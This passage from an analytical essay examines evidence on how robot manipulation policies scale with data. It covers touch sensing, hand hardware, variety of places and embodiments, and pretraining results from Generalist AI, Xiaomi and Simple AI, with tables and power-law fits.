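| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

An experiment with 1,000 hours of data could show that touch data helps, but not why. With 10 million hours, touch data would either be irrelevant or help more than any additional amount of video.

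Teleoperation can hide this floor. If the operator couldn't feel the object, the recorded movements can't depend on touch, so a policy trained on them loses nothing by lacking touch data. But tasks that need touch rarely get into the dataset. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, points out that towels and T-shirts suit current methods because handling them requires neither strong wrists nor precision better than one to three centimetres. Handheld-gripper recordings and human video are a fairer test of Brooks's claim, since those demonstrators could feel what they were doing.

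### Robots with and without touch

In most direct comparisons so far, policies with touch data do better than those without it. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, fitted one finger of a gripper with a soft pad and a camera inside that films how the pad deforms. They trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without the pad's data, then gave each 30 trials on each of three tasks. With the pad's data, successes rose from 14 to 23 at turning a test tube and inserting it into a holder, from 18 to 25 at wiping a blackboard, and from 20 to 23 at inserting a peg. The overall rise in success rate, from 58% to 79%, is too large to put down to chance, though the gain on the peg task alone could easily be chance.

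The same experiment is relevant to Brooks's point about presenting the data well. The robot succeeded in 66 of 90 trials with the pad's raw images, 71 when separate maps of the pad's shape and sideways stretch were added, and 77 with a better way of combining touch with vision. Brooks would expect these improvements, but gaps of five or six trials are too small to be sure.

Other teams report similar or larger gains. In *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), touch raised average success from 40% to 54% on one set of four tasks and from 33% to 77% on another set of two. *PCTac* (2026), which introduces a new touch sensor, reports 32% success without it and 76% with it. VLAs benefit too, according to the survey *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), although engineers have to add touch without disrupting what the model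 learned from images and text. These researchers chose tasks where contact matters, and some had a sensor to promote, so the results don't measure how much touch would help with an average manual job.

The most useful experiment for scaling varies the amount of data as well. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SwapBot*, taught a robot to brush sauce onto tofu, lift it with tongs and slice it with a knife. Averaging the success rates for the three skills, from the one training run that they tabulate in full, gives this:

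| Demonstrations per skill | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 30% |
| 40 | 20% | 45% |
| 60 | 27% | 50% |
| 80 | 45% | 58% |
| 100 | 63% | 82% |

With touch, the robot did as well after 40 demonstrations as it did after 80 without touch. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that touch helps most when data is scarce, but the gap in these averages only narrows from 23 points to 18, and each average comes from 60 trials. Both averages are still rising at 100 demonstrations. The experiment shows that touch reduces the number of demonstrations needed for this task, but it is far too small to show whether vision alone would eventually do as well.

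Some of the benefit of touch data remains even when the robot has no touch sensors. *Spark-0* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,000 hours of people working in pressure-sensing gloves. During pretraining, the model had to mark on the camera image where the hand was touching something. On a benchmark where the robot had only cameras, it succeeded 71.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% when it was pretrained on the same data with touch removed. On a real robot with touch sensors, the gain was smaller, from 44% to 52%.

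*Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) uses a network to predict touch readings from images. Across six simulated tasks, the average success rate was 53.6% with vision, 58.2% with real touch and 57.5% with predicted touch. The predictions can't contain information that the images lacked, so they must have helped the policy use what was already visible. On these tasks, touch therefore added little that cameras miss.

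This substitute for touch may be fragile. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a policy that received touch data only during training averaged 77.5% success on four simulated tasks. Changing the camera set-up lowered its success rate by 19 points on average, and its success at inserting a tube fell from 92% to 58%.

Robots can also do a fair amount without touch data. $\pi_0$ folds laundry using cameras and joint angles. The joint angles give a crude measure of force, since a gripper that stops short of its commanded position is probably holding something. In *The Role of Touch* (2025), a simulated hand learned to reorient objects using vision alone. Adding touch increased its consecutive successes by up to 26% and made learning three times faster. Brooks is right that touch helps, but the evidence doesn't show that every dexterous task requires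 it.

If robots do need touch, the next question is how much touch data they need, because little exists. *TouchScale* (2026) presents 500 hours of human vision-and-touch recordings as a large dataset, and notes that it was unclear whether the scaling trends for human video would extend to touch. Two results hint that a small amount could be enough. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added touch to a policy that had none in its pretraining. With 50 demonstrations per task, the policy averaged 77.5% on six tasks, against 45.2% for the best rival without touch pretraining. *VTAM* (2026) also used touch only from task demonstrations, and reports results comparable to models pretrained on over 30,000 hours of largely visual and tactile robot data.

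If those results hold up, companies can keep collecting ordinary recordings and add touch during post-training. In the near term, that would support the case for scaling. It would help less with general dexterity, because a generally dexterous robot would have to learn most new tasks without 50 touch demonstrations of each.

### The limits of robot hands

More or better data can't fix a hand that is too weak or breaks too often. Brooks points out that the parallel-jaw gripper, two flat fingers that open and close, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the dominant robot hand. He says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. He gives no test figures, and hands have improved since he wrote. Interviewed for Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* in May 2026, Goldberg said many new hands at a conference in China had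 impressed him, but humanoids still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

Sensing is also far behind human skin. The gloves used by Chen and colleagues, which fit both human and robot hands, have 460 sensing points each. The researchers ignored 140 of them because bending the fingers produced false pressure readings. That leaves 320 points, compared with about 17,000 receptors in a human hand. Zhang and colleagues say their sensors have low resolution and wear out easily. Wear affects learning as well as maintenance, because a worn sensor may give readings that no longer match the training data.

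Zhang and colleagues avoid humanlike hands, partly because their complexity makes them expensive to maintain and control. Their robot changes tools in about ten seconds, using adapters that cost under $10 each. General dexterity depends on which tasks a robot can do, not what it looks like, so a rack of tools could in principle replace much of the finger skill. But tools won't cover every task, and someone still has to make an adapter for each new tool.

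If the robot's hand is the main limit, success should level off at about the same point however much data the policy gets, with or without touch sensing. A simple check is to have a skilled operator attempt the tasks through the same hand. If the operator succeeds 95% of the time and the policy 60%, better data or training could still close the gap. If the operator fails too, the cause may be the hand or the operator's poor view and lack of touch feedback, and more recordings of the same kind won't help much. If the hand is the cause, a better one could raise success at any given amount of data, which makes forecasts based on today's robots less reliable, whether they turn out too optimistic or too pessimistic.

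## What more demonstrations, objects, places and robot types add

A thousand demonstrations can show one bottle in one kitchen or a thousand bottles in a thousand kitchens, and both datasets can contain the same number of hours. If one trains robots much better than the other, forecasts based on hours alone will be wrong. So researchers have varied the demonstrations, objects, places and robots separately to see which matter.

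### New places and objects versus repeated demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Tsinghua University, is the founding study. The group collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. Most of the work went into two tasks, each with its own policies. In one, the robot picks up a capped drinks bottle, mimics pouring it into a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and puts it on a mouse pad, facing forwards.

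For each task, the researchers recorded demonstrations with 32 different objects in one place, then with one object in 32 places, then in 32 places that each had a different object. They made 120 demonstrations per object or place. They trained 21 policies on each collection, using between 1 and 32 of the objects or places and between 3% and 100% of the demonstrations.

They tested each policy in 40 trials with objects or places absent from its training data. A tester who did not know which policy was running gave each step of the task up to three points. The final score is the points earned as a share of the maximum, so like task progress, it gives partial credit.

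Lin and colleagues published the raw scores, so we can compare results from roughly the same number of demonstrations spread over more places. The first four rows below each use about 450 demonstrations in total, and the last uses eight times as many.

| Places, each with its own object | Demonstrations per place | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 112 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
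| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 32 | about 112 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

On the mouse task, spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many places more than doubled the score. Recording eight times as many demonstrations in those 32 places then added only 0.07. The difference was smaller for pouring, where adding places raised the score by 0.18 and adding demonstrations raised it by about 0.10.

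More demonstrations with the same objects and places eventually stop helping. In a separate experiment with 16 places and four objects in each, the pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400, but was 0.73 with 6,400. The more places the data covered, the more demonstrations it took for scores to level off. It took about 400 for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. That is about 50 per place in every case, so a team that adds places has to add demonstrations in proportion.

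Extra objects in the same place help only when there are few places. Using four objects per place instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36 with one place, but made no difference with 16.

Based on these results, the researchers recommend collecting data in 32 places, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of towel trials and 90% of charger trials, similar to its 85% at pouring and 92.5% at placing the mouse. Results were weaker in some places, including one where it managed only two pours in five.

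The recipe also relies on the policy's vision network being pretrained on a large, existing collection of images. When Lin and colleagues started from an untrained network instead, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

If an afternoon means four hours, the two new tasks took 16 person-hours, or about 8 each. At that rate, the half-million hours that Generalist AI had recorded by April 2026 would cover some 60,000 tasks. Robots still can't do most manual work, partly because these two tasks are easy. The towel was already folded several times and needed one more fold, and Lin and colleagues say that more dexterous tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per place. A 90% success rate is also too low for most jobs. The most important reason for general dexterity is that a policy trained on towels learns nothing about chargers. The researchers didn't study generalization to tasks outside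 the training data because they thought it would take data from thousands of tasks.

### Which curve the results follow

To describe the trend, Lin and colleagues took the gap between each score and a perfect 1 and fitted it with a power law,

$$G = \beta x^{-\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the number of objects, places or both. They obtained these exponents:

| What varied | Pouring, $\alpha$ | Mouse, $\alpha$ |
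|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Places | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Both together | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Each doubling cuts the gap by 28% to 44%. There was no clear power law when only the number of demonstrations varied.

These exponents are not comparable with those for action error, such as the ones in company announcements. Lin and colleagues also fitted the squared action error of the same policies. With places and objects varying together, the exponent was 0.32 for both tasks, about half the exponent for the scores. One possible reason is that some of the action error is harmless variation between demonstrators, which doesn't shrink with more data. They also found, as Cowling did, that a policy with lower error can perform worse. Training the vision network with a method that needs less compute gave a lower error than full training, but a pouring score of 0.72 instead of 0.90.

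*Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a power law is the right curve. In its system, a separate detector draws a box around the object to be handled, so the policy only has to learn how to handle whatever is in the box. The researchers trained policies on 1 to 16 kinds of object for rubbish-disposal and drink-fetching tasks, and gave each policy 480 trials on 16 unseen objects. They then fitted four curves to the gap.

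| Curve | $R^2$, rubbish disposal | $R^2$, drink fetching |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Saturating (levels off above zero) | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Power law | 0.944 | 0.992 |
| Logarithmic | 0.964 | 0.869 |

The exponential fits best on both tasks and the saturating curve comes second, though it barely beats the power law on drink fetching. The power law describes the gap, which shrinks towards zero, so the score never passes 100%. Wu and colleagues' argument that a bounded curve makes more sense because a power law implies unlimited growth therefore doesn't work here. The curves differ in how fast the last part of the gap closes and whether it closes completely.

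An exponential, $G = \beta e^{-kx}$, removes a fixed percentage of the gap with each added object, while a power law removes a fixed percentage each time the number of objects doubles. Their predictions are similar at first but later differ widely. In Lin and colleagues' results for places and objects together, an exponential fits the six mouse scores better than the power law does, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.94 when the gap is on a logarithmic scale, but it fits the pouring scores worse, at 0.93 against 0.98. The power law predicts that a mouse score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, while the exponential predicts 57. If the true curve levels off at a gap of more than 0.01, no number of places would be enough to reach that score.

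Doubling the number of places again, to 64, would largely settle which curve fits the mouse task. The power law predicts a score of about 0.93 there, and the exponential about 0.99. Lin and colleagues left testing their prediction to future work.

A simple model suggests that both curves could be right, over different ranges. Suppose that objects come in types, that the robot can handle a type only if it has seen one in training, and that type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all objects. After training on $x$ random objects, the expected failure rate is

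$$G(x) = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^x.$$

If there are only a few types and all are equally common, the total falls exponentially, and the robot soon sees every type. If a few types are common and a great many are rare, the common ones drop out of the total quickly but the rare ones remain much longer, so the total can fall like a power law over a long range. Computer mice may be close to the first case, but the contents of people's homes are surely closer to the second, so it would be unwise to extrapolate an exponential from 16 objects on a table to household work in general.

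Even the number of objects is a crude measure of variety. Wu and colleagues trained 20 policies on different random sets of eight objects, and their performance varied considerably. For rubbish disposal, policies trained on sets with a wide range of shapes did markedly better. A company that chooses its objects well could therefore do better than any of these curves predict for a while, and one that records eight near-identical cups would do worse.

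### The average of many studies

These experiments covered only two tasks each, so they can't show what is typical. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for a typical exponent in 327 papers on robot foundation models and language models used in robotics. Only 13% of the papers included any scaling study, and only 20 papers reported how success changed with at least three amounts of data. Sartor and Thompson fitted a power law plus a constant to the failure rate in each series of results, and report a mean exponent of 0.28 for data.

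| Fits | Mean exponent | Data needed to halve failures above the constant |
|---|---|---|
| All 131 | 0.28 | 12 times as much |
| 15 on familiar tasks | 0.39 | 6 times as much |
| 27 on unfamiliar tasks | 0.16 | about 90 times as much |

The last row is the most relevant to general dexterity and the most discouraging. It is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its exponent runs from 0.09 to 0.22, so halving the failures could take anywhere from 25 to 1,600 times as much data. The familiar and unfamiliar tasks also often came from different papers, so some of the difference between the rows may not be due to familiarity.

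The overall average may also be unreliable. The fitted curve has three adjustable constants, and some series have only three points, so a close fit proves little. Sartor and Thompson kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which covered 87% of the series and excluded any in which more data made the robot worse. The 131 fits come from at most 20 papers, so they are not all independent, and the true uncertainty is wider than the reported intervals.

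The papers also count demonstrations without separating new situations from repeats. This probably explains much of the difference between the average exponent of 0.28 and the much steeper ones that Lin and colleagues found for objects and places. If a dataset grows mainly by repetition, its scaling curve should be shallow even if new objects and places are still valuable.

Averaging the exponents of unlike tasks also makes progress look faster than it would be. Suppose a robot starts out failing at everything, and as data grows, its failure rate falls with an exponent of 0.39 on half of its tasks and 0.16 on the other half. After a thousandfold increase in data, it fails 7% of the time on the first half and about 34% on the second, or about 20% overall. The average exponent predicts 15%. After a millionfold increase, the overall failure rate is about 6%, but the average exponent predicts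 about 2%. By then, the tasks that improve slowly account for nearly all of the failures, so a forecast for most manual work should depend on how those tasks scale, which is hard to tell from the published average.

Sartor and Thompson write that they are not trying to predict how any particular model will perform, and they note that the best results from each series averaged only 67% success. Their work is good evidence that more data usually helps and that the rate of improvement varies a lot, but it would be a poor basis for predicting when robots will become dexterous.

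### How many homes are enough

Physical Intelligence ran a more realistic test of variety with $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to its laundry-folding model $\pi_0$. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes how the company recorded about 400 hours of wheeled two-armed robots doing chores in around 100 homes. It then post-trained copies of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every copy was post-trained on the same number of distinct examples, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding more places.

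The robots put dishes in a sink, packed items into a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed in mock rooms absent from the training data. Average task progress generally rose with the number of locations. In a second test, the robot had to pick out a named object and put it in the right place. Success also rose steadily with more locations, but faster for new examples of familiar kinds of object than for kinds the robot had never handled.

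The experiment's most useful comparison is with a control model trained on data from the test rooms themselves. The model trained in 104 other locations did about as well, so after roughly a hundred homes, working in an unfamiliar room was no longer much of a handicap on these tasks. The remaining failures must mostly have had other causes, such as clumsy grasps or poor planning, and adding more homes would probably do little to fix those. As the number of training locations grows, performance would level off near what the robot can do in a room it knows, which is still short of perfect.

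A hundred homes may not be enough for every household task. The four tidying jobs involve few of the differences between homes, and cooking or repairs would involve far more. Physical Intelligence both built the model and scored the trials, and the scores give credit for partly finished jobs. The robot performed about as well in three real homes as it had in the mock rooms, with ten trials per task in each home.

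The hundred homes were enough only because the model had other training data. The company trained one copy only on the data from the 104 locations and another only on data from the test rooms, and both did significantly worse. The 400 hours from the wheeled robots were a small part of the full training mixture, and much of the rest came from other robots.

### Recordings from other robots

Pooling data across robots became popular with *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration that combined 60 datasets from 22 types of robot. Lin and colleagues put the total at over a million recorded attempts. The collaboration trained policies on the mixture without disguising the differences between robots, and reported that data from other robots improved performance.

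*DROID* (2024) focused instead on variety of places, and published instructions for copying its robot set-up. Over 12 months, 50 people on three continents recorded 76,000 demonstrations of 86 tasks in 564 scenes. These totaled 350 hours, less than Generalist AI said it was adding every six hours or so in late 2025. *DROID* reported that policies trained with this data also performed and generalized better. Lin and colleagues still had to collect their own data for their experiment, because existing datasets, including these two, didn't cover enough places and objects for any single task.

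Open X-Embodiment is also less varied than its 22 robots suggest. Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) found in *OXE-AugE* that four types of robot account for over 85% of the collection's real recordings, and that most of its datasets use one robot in one setting. A policy can learn to associate a robot with its usual background, which doesn't help when either changes. Policies trained on the collection still need further training to control a new robot.

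Ji, Goldberg and colleagues tried to fix the imbalance with software. It cuts the robot out of each image, fills in the background, and pastes in a simulated robot of another type whose gripper follows the same path. They applied it to 16 of the datasets, using up to nine simulated robots for each, and produced over 4.4 million recordings, more than three times as many as in the original collection.

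They first tested the idea in simulation. They took 200 demonstrations of each of five tasks, all by one type of robot arm, and converted them to four other types. They then tested each policy on a type of arm that was not in its training data, original or converted. A policy trained only on the original demonstrations did poorly. Adding demonstrations converted to one other type of arm helped somewhat, and adding three types helped much more, often bringing the policy close to one trained on demonstrations converted to the target arm.

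For arms already in the training data, extra robot types added little. A policy trained only on converted recordings of its own arm succeeded 26% to 65% of the time, depending on the arm. Adding the original demonstrations improved this by 9% to 19%. Adding all the other types as well gave the best result in only 60% of cases, and by small margins. Training on a variety of robots seems to help mainly when the robot is new to the policy.

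The trials on real robots support the same conclusion. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two existing VLAs, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, on data from a small arm with a black gripper, then ran them on a larger arm with a white gripper and again with a modified gripper that had colourful pads. Training on all the converted versions of the data improved average success by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for $\pi_0$. With the modified gripper, their success rates reached 75% and 82%, respectively. Ji and colleagues describe these as gains on unseen combinations of arm and gripper, but the converted data already included one of the two combinations, and the figure for each model and gripper comes from only 40 trials of mostly simple pick-and-place tasks.

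The converted recordings help the policy learn which parts of the image to ignore, but they shouldn't count as 4.4 million demonstrations in a forecast. The gripper follows the same path to the same object in the same room as in the originals, so they contain no new grasps or tasks.

Pooling real recordings can add more than that, because other robots may have been in other places and done other things. *$\pi_{0.5}$* provides the best evidence. Its training data included recordings from arms on fixed mounts in many homes, and from various robots doing a wide range of tasks in laboratories. Removing either source made the wheeled robots significantly worse at their chores, and removing both was worse still. The fixed arms were lighter and easier to transport than the wheeled robots, so the company could use them to record in more homes. Text and images from the web made no significant difference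 to the chores, but they helped the robot recognize unfamiliar kinds of object.

There is less evidence that pooling hurts, but a few warning signs are clear. Ji and colleagues found that when an image generator, rather than a simulator, drew the new robots, success fell by 27% to 30%, because the generated grippers were sometimes in the wrong position. Poorly matched data can therefore hurt performance a lot. In two of the 16 datasets, many movements were out of reach for the smallest arm, so the researchers left those conversions out. Their method also assumes that every robot can use the same strategy, which is reasonable for grippers with two or three fingers that close on an object. But data from a gripper that can only pinch a screw would do little to teach a more capable hand to roll it between its fingertips.

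Physical Intelligence handles the trade-off by including laboratory recordings from many embodiments in pretraining but leaving them out of post-training, so that the model can focus on moving around and working in homes. It seems a sensible default to use data from many robots while the model is learning what objects and rooms are like, then finish with data from robots and places close to the ones it will work with. This also means that each new robot design will probably need some data of its own in addition to other robots' recordings.

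## Results from pretraining on large sets of handheld-gripper recordings

A handheld gripper is in effect another embodiment, and it is cheap enough to use in thousands of homes and workplaces, so companies have run experiments with far more data than Lin and colleagues could collect. Generalist AI and Xiaomi have published the largest. Two smaller experiments, by Simple AI and Astribot, help separate the effect of new recordings from that of more training. All four companies tested their own models.

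### GEN-0 and its missing exponent

Generalist AI derived its power law for GEN-0 by pretraining copies of the model on different subsets of 270,000 hours of recordings. The company then post-trained each copy on 16 sets of tasks at once, ranging from building with Lego to packing fast food, and more pretraining lowered the error on all 16. Different people had recorded the pretraining and post-training data in different places, so the gains didn't come only from the model having already seen the rooms.

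Few groups could run this experiment at this scale. Generalist AI says its system can process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training. At that speed, one pass through 270,000 hours of recordings would take about four and a half days.

The law predicts the error after post-training from the number of "action trajectories" in the pretraining data. The text of the announcement doesn't give the exponent, the constant or the length of an action trajectory, so outsiders can't tell how fast the error falls or convert the law into hours of data. This is a serious omission for forecasting because the exponent determines how much more data it takes to halve the error.

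In Generalist AI's blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining made GEN-0 better at any given amount of task-specific data, even just 5.6 hours. But GEN-0 still needed over 550 hours of task-specific data, along with the full pretraining set, to reach its highest success rates, which were up to 99% in some cases. The company charts average success rates but doesn't give trial counts in its text, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference between copies of the model is noise.

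The 1-billion-parameter model's early stall showed up in its error on a long task absent from the training data. Generalist AI likens the stall to ossification, in which further data barely changes a small network's weights. Researchers had previously seen ossification in language models with around 10 million parameters, so robot models may need to be roughly a hundred times larger to avoid it. But all the published curves come from one design and one training procedure, and a billion-parameter model with different settings might not stall at the same point.

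The announcement's most detailed figures compare kinds of data rather than amounts. Generalist AI pretrained models on eight datasets from three suppliers, some covering specific tasks and others recording people doing anything they liked. On dexterous tasks, the worst dataset gave an error less than 5% higher than the best. Mixing two of one supplier's datasets gave a higher error than using either alone, though Generalist AI thinks such models may learn better from practice later because their predictions are more varied. The comparison shows that the choice of recordings makes some difference, but because it doesn't list the datasets' sizes, it can't support the company's broader claim that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

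### Why GEN-1's 99% can't isolate data

In April 2026, Generalist AI compared GEN-1 with the November version of GEN-0 and with a copy of GEN-0 that had skipped pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because both models are versions of GEN-0 and differ mainly in whether they were pretrained. But the comparison is between no recordings and 270,000 hours of them, so it doesn't show how well a model pretrained on half as many hours would have done. The benefit also varied a lot, from 20 percentage points on phones to 68 on boxes.

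The further rise to 99% is much weaker evidence about the effect of data, because the dataset only roughly doubled. For data alone to explain the rise, the failure rate would have to follow a power law with an exponent of about 5.8, compared with Sartor and Thompson's average of 0.28.

GEN-1 also had more computing power, in addition to the new algorithms and other changes described earlier. One of those changes, reinforcement learning (practice on the task), could by itself account for a large part of the improvement. It exposes the robot to its own mistakes on the same task that the company then tests, and similar practice had already made $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ more reliable.

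GEN-1's speed also suggests that practice mattered. The robot folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0, and Generalist AI says it can work faster than its demonstrations, which imitation alone wouldn't achieve. But the company also credits the quick, natural movements in its pretraining data and the new way of running the model, so the improvement has several possible causes.

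The hour of robot data per task may matter more for general dexterity than the 99% success rate, because GEN-1 had to learn both the robot's body and the task in that hour. In some tests, it matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data and training steps. The announcement doesn't specify whether the hour includes the robot's own practice. If it doesn't, the total robot time could be much higher. The announcement also reports long unbroken runs on several tasks, but these are evidence of reliability, not of the value of data.

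Training GEN-1 again with all the new methods but only GEN-0's 270,000 hours of data would directly test how much the extra data helped. If success stayed close to 99%, the extra data would have contributed little on these tasks. The announcement doesn't include this test, so the comparison between the two models doesn't provide a scaling exponent that could be used in a forecast.

### Xiaomi's robot trials

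*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026) provides the best published evidence on how robot success changes with the amount of gripper data. Xiaomi's team pretrained copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of gripper recordings, the largest amount being roughly a fifth of its full collection. It then gave these copies, and one without gripper pretraining, the same post-training on robot recordings.

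The robots then attempted four jobs familiar from post-training, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in new environments.

| Hours of gripper recordings | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

The first 2,500 hours of recordings more than doubled the success rate, while the last 10,000 added 6 percentage points. The success rate for storing shoes rose most, from 0% without gripper pretraining to 75% with all 20,000 hours. Xiaomi's team found that the gains were largest on tasks with a lot of contact, which is surprising if Brooks is right that recordings without touch can't teach such tasks. This finding doesn't refute him, because placing shoes on a rack takes far less delicacy than lighting a match.

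### A rough exponent for failures

The team didn't fit a formula to these success rates, but they are enough for a rough estimate. The calculation here is independent of Xiaomi's and leaves out the 5,000-hour model, whose average success rate appears only on a chart. From 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%. If it followed a power law, the exponent would be

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(0.47/0.25)}{\ln(20{,}000/2{,}500)} = \frac{0.63}{2.08} \approx 0.30,$$

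and the failure rate $F$ after $D$ hours would be about

$$F(D) = 0.25\left(\frac{D}{20{,}000}\right)^{-0.3}.$$

The formula gives 31% at 10,000 hours, matching the measured figure. As in the earlier example with the same exponent, halving that figure takes about ten times the data. The exponent is close to Sartor and Thompson's average but much shallower than those Lin and colleagues found by adding places and objects. Xiaomi's result covers the whole process of pretraining on many tasks and then adapting to a robot, so it is a better guide to what a company gets from its next 10,000 hours.

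The close match at 10,000 hours is weak support for a power law, because other curves fit almost as well, including a log-linear curve and a power law that levels off at a failure rate of 10% (a floor chosen for illustration). All three curves below match the results at 2,500 and 20,000 hours, so only the middle row tests them.

| Hours | Measured failure rate | Power law | Log-linear | Power law with a 10% floor |
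|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With the floor included, the exponent for the failures that data can remove is 0.43 rather than 0.30. The simple power law also predicts an infinite failure rate at zero hours. One fix is to assume that the vision-language model and the robot recordings already provide the equivalent of some gripper data. If that equivalent is about 940 hours, the curve fits all four results to within a percentage point, with an exponent of 0.35. So the exponent depends on the choice of formula even without extrapolating past 20,000 hours.

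These success rates are also subject to chance, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* doesn't give the number of trials behind them. If there were 20 trials per task, or 80 per model, the 95% interval for the exponent would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.5, and the 6-point gain from the last doubling could easily be due to chance. The three results lie on a smooth curve, but with so few trials, some of that smoothness would also be due to chance.

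The length of training also complicates the result. At 12.5% and 25% of the data, the validation error fell and then began to rise, a sign of overfitting (memorizing the recordings instead of learning from them), so the team stopped those runs early. At 50% and 100%, the error was still falling when training ended. Longer training might have improved those models further, in which case the true exponent would be greater than 0.30.

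The main limit is that the post-training never changed and already included the four tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how the failure rate would fall on tasks that nobody had demonstrated on a robot. Sartor and Thompson's results suggest that it would fall more slowly. More or better robot recordings might also lower the whole curve without any new gripper data. The −0.3 power is a reasonable starting point for familiar household tasks, but any date that depends on extending it to millions of hours should come with a wide range.

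### More data or a larger model

Xiaomi's team also trained models of about 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours. The models succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time, respectively. The team concludes that data is the main bottleneck, because prediction error varied less with model size than with the amount of data.

The success rates support this conclusion less clearly. Using eight times as much data raised success by 22 points, or about 7 per doubling, while using a model four times as large raised it by 18 points, or about 9 per doubling. On the power law above, the 5-billion-parameter model would need only about 4,600 hours of data to match the 2-billion one trained on 20,000, so going from 2 to 5 billion parameters helped more than quadrupling the data would have.

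The next increase in size, to 10 billion parameters, helped about as much as training on 1.8 times the data. Success rose from 75% to 92% with shoes but fell from 80% to 77% with the sofa. These differences could easily be noise, but they fit a pattern in which models that are too small make poor use of data and sufficiently large ones benefit less from growing further. Generalist AI's stalled billion-parameter model fits the same pattern. Larger models also take longer to compute each movement, so a company can't keep enlarging them without eventually slowing the robot or paying for faster chips.

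No published robot trial compares Xiaomi's 20,000-hour model with its full 100,000-hour model, so the effect of the other 80,000 hours is unknown. After brief fine-tuning on four new tasks, the full model had a 75% success rate, compared with 40% for $\pi_{0.5}$, but the two models differ in design and robot data as well as in gripper recordings.

The full model is still far from general dexterity. RoboDojo is a benchmark of more than 40 simulated tasks that test skills including precision, memory and carrying out long sequences of steps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an average success rate of 13.9%, the best of the ten models compared. On the benchmark's open-ended instructions, the model succeeded 3.6% of the time. Simulated objects look and behave differently from real ones, so some of these failures may have little to do with dexterity, but over 100,000 hours of recordings still didn't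 give the model a general ability to handle whatever it encounters.

### One pass through 4,000 hours

*HiFi-UMI* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a power law relating a model's error to its progress through a single training run, not to the size of the dataset. The researchers' company, Simple AI, built a glove-like gripper that tracks the wearer's hand to within about 3 millimetres, and has used it to record over 20,000 hours. They pretrained the model on one pass through 4,000 of those hours and measured its error on withheld recordings as training progressed. The error fell by 61% over the run, and the part of it above an estimated floor followed a power law with an exponent of 0.268.

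The horizontal axis of that curve shows how many examples the model has processed from a fixed dataset. Even in a single pass, where each example is new, this differs from adding data because training programs usually shuffle their examples. A tenth of the way through, a model has seen short pieces of nearly every home and task in the collection, whereas a separate dataset of 400 hours would probably contain far fewer of them. The model has also had less training by that point, so part of the later improvement comes from training for longer. Wei and colleagues say that their fit doesn't measure dataset size. The similarity between its exponent and the 0.30 from Xiaomi's trials is therefore probably a coincidence, especially as one exponent is for prediction error and the other for failures.

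The results on unfamiliar tasks are more informative. On ten tasks absent from pretraining, the error fell by 41%, and the exponent was only 0.095. At that exponent, halving the error above the floor takes about 1,500 times as much training exposure, compared with about 13 times at the exponent of 0.268 for familiar tasks. Progress on new tasks can therefore be very slow even when the curve for familiar tasks looks encouraging.

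In *HiFi-UMI*, placing objects on or in things made up over a third of the pretraining footage, and the model improved fastest on new tasks with utensils and tableware. Folding cloth made up less than 1%, and the model improved more slowly on new folding tasks. The researchers conclude that covering the kind of physical interaction a task requires matters more than including the particular object. If so, a company could speed up progress on unfamiliar tasks by recording the interactions it has neglected, while more footage of cups and plates would do little to help a robot fold shirts.

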